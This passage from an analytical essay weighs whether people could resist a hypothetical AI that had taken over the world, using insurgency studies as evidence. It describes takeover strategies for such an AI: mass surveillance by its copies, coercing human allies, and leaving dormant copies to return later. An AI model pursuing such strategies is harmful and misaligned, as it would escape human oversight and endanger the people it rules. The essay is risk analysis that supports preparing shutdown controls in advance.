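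Changes of leadership also seem to matter. Fearon and Laitin found that such changes helped end nine of the 22 finished wars in their sample. The rebels won four of the nine, the government won four, and one ended in power-sharing. An AI would have no president to die or lose an election, but it could still capture the resisters' commanders, so leadership changes could help only the AI.

The AI might also know far more about the population than any past government. Three hundred million copies would be one for every 27 people on Earth. East Germany's secret police, usually treated as an extreme case, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for roughly every 180 people. Most copies would presumably have other work, but if a tenth of them watched people, there would still be one for every 270 people, working without sleep. 80,000 Hours notes that better lie detection could help a regime remove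 anyone who did not believe in it. An AI could use the same technology to find people secretly feeding the resisters.

Karnofsky also expects AIs to recruit human allies with threats and promises of better treatment, so some people might side with them. Insurgents have often suffered more from neighbours who informed on them than from soldiers.

Still, an AI might leave some remote hills and mountains alone, as past rulers often did when controlling them was not worth the effort. People might survive there for a long time, although such refuges were already shrinking under ordinary governments. The people there would probably be safe only as long as they posed no threat to the AI, and so would survive without defeating it.

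### What the AI would need

Foreign help matters less if the ruler depends on the people it rules. Gruetzemacher lists five things an advanced AI would need in order to operate worldwide: data centres, computer networks, robots, factories, and the generation and distribution of electricity. Some of these alone would be enough for it to survive in one region.

If people still did much of the work in power stations and chip factories, they could resist without a foreign government's help by striking, working badly or sabotaging the equipment. Suppose a tenth of the AI's remaining computers failed every year and resisters stopped all production of new ones. The AI would still have 48% of its computers after seven years and 35% after ten, which is about how long the median insurgency lasted in RAND's counts. During those years it could find other workers or build robots.

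Sabotage would also hurt people. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe, and that billions could be at risk without electricity. Resisters who cut power to a city would harm the people they relied on for food and shelter.

Even if resistance succeeded, the victory might not last. Gruetzemacher thinks a hostile AI could leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and return once people became less vigilant. Defeated insurgents have similarly waited in foreign camps and then returned.

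People's power over the AI would therefore be greatest before a takeover or soon after one. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing in advance, for example by building physical shutdown controls into power systems and requiring hardware authorisation before autonomous machines can act. These measures are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. They might make resistance very difficult rather than hopeless, but resisters could hardly install them once the AI controlled the factories.

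### Is the AI really without rivals?

An AI that ruled the whole world would have no sponsor to rescue it. In Hungary in 1956, by Fearon and Laitin's account, the Soviet Union sent 200,000 troops and 2,500 tanks to crush a revolt while the Hungarian army stayed neutral. The AI might not need such help, because it would already control every army in the world. It also could not lose a patron, as Batista and Mengistu did. For a ruler this strong, having no sponsor is probably an advantage overall.

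If one state stayed outside the AI's control, it could provide resistance elsewhere with sanctuary, arms and a market. But it would have to defend itself against the combined industry of the rest of the world. Nuclear weapons kept the American army out of Pakistan but might not deter an AI that could disable them or that cared little about the cities it would lose.

Rival AIs with different goals might also arm people in each other's territory, as states have done for centuries. Those people would have a sponsor, but it might drop them when it got a better offer, as the Shah of Iran dropped the Iraqi Kurds. It could also be just as misaligned as the AI they were fighting.

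Copies of a single dominant AI could come to disagree if they learned different things or worked in different places. Finnveden and colleagues think that stored records of the original goals could prevent this. If they are wrong, a split could create the outside powers that resisters had lacked, much as the split in Uganda's army gave Museveni an opening.

### Why past wars cannot settle the question

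Even the insurgencies that researchers class as unsupported took place in a world of many states. There were always states that could have helped, neighbours that refugees might reach and foreign buyers for whatever the rebels could sell. The governments they fought also had to consider how other countries would react.

A study of hospitals would have a similar problem. A researcher could measure how much better patients do in towns with a hospital than in towns without one, but this would not show what happens in a country with no doctors at all, because patients in towns without a hospital can travel to one elsewhere. Data from more towns would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this limitation.

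The tables could be misleading in either direction. Rebels without a sponsor may have benefited from the outside world in ways that researchers never recorded, which would make resistance to a global ruler harder than the tables imply. Fearon and Laitin name three wars in their sample, in Cuba, Uganda and East Timor, that rebels won without a decisive change in foreign military support. But in East Timor the rebels won mainly because of international diplomatic pressure on Indonesia, and there would be nobody to apply such pressure to a globally dominant AI. On the other hand, many insurgents lost because foreign powers helped the government, and the AI would have no such help.

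Evidence about causes that don't depend on there being many states still applies under a globally dominant AI, though the percentages don't. Fighters would still need food and ammunition, and informers could still betray them.

### When the conclusion holds, weakens or fails

How much weaker resistance would be depends mostly on the kind of AI that people faced.

- The conclusion holds if the AI controls every territory, its copies share the same goals, machines can do all the work it needs and it can watch most of the population. Resisters would then lack foreign help and also most of the substitutes that past insurgents found at home. In the model, p_R would be close to zero and p_G would be high.
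- It weakens if people still run power plants and factories, if the AI relies on human police who might change sides, or if it has little interest in large areas of rough country. It also weakens if much of a ruler's usual chance of winning comes from foreign help, as in the bottom row of the table. People might then hold out for a long time, though holding out would not bring them close to taking power.
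- It fails if a free state or a rival AI survives and wants to help, or if the AI splits into hostile factions, since people would then have an outside power after all. It would also fail if the AI needed human workers so badly that a general strike could stop it before it could replace them.
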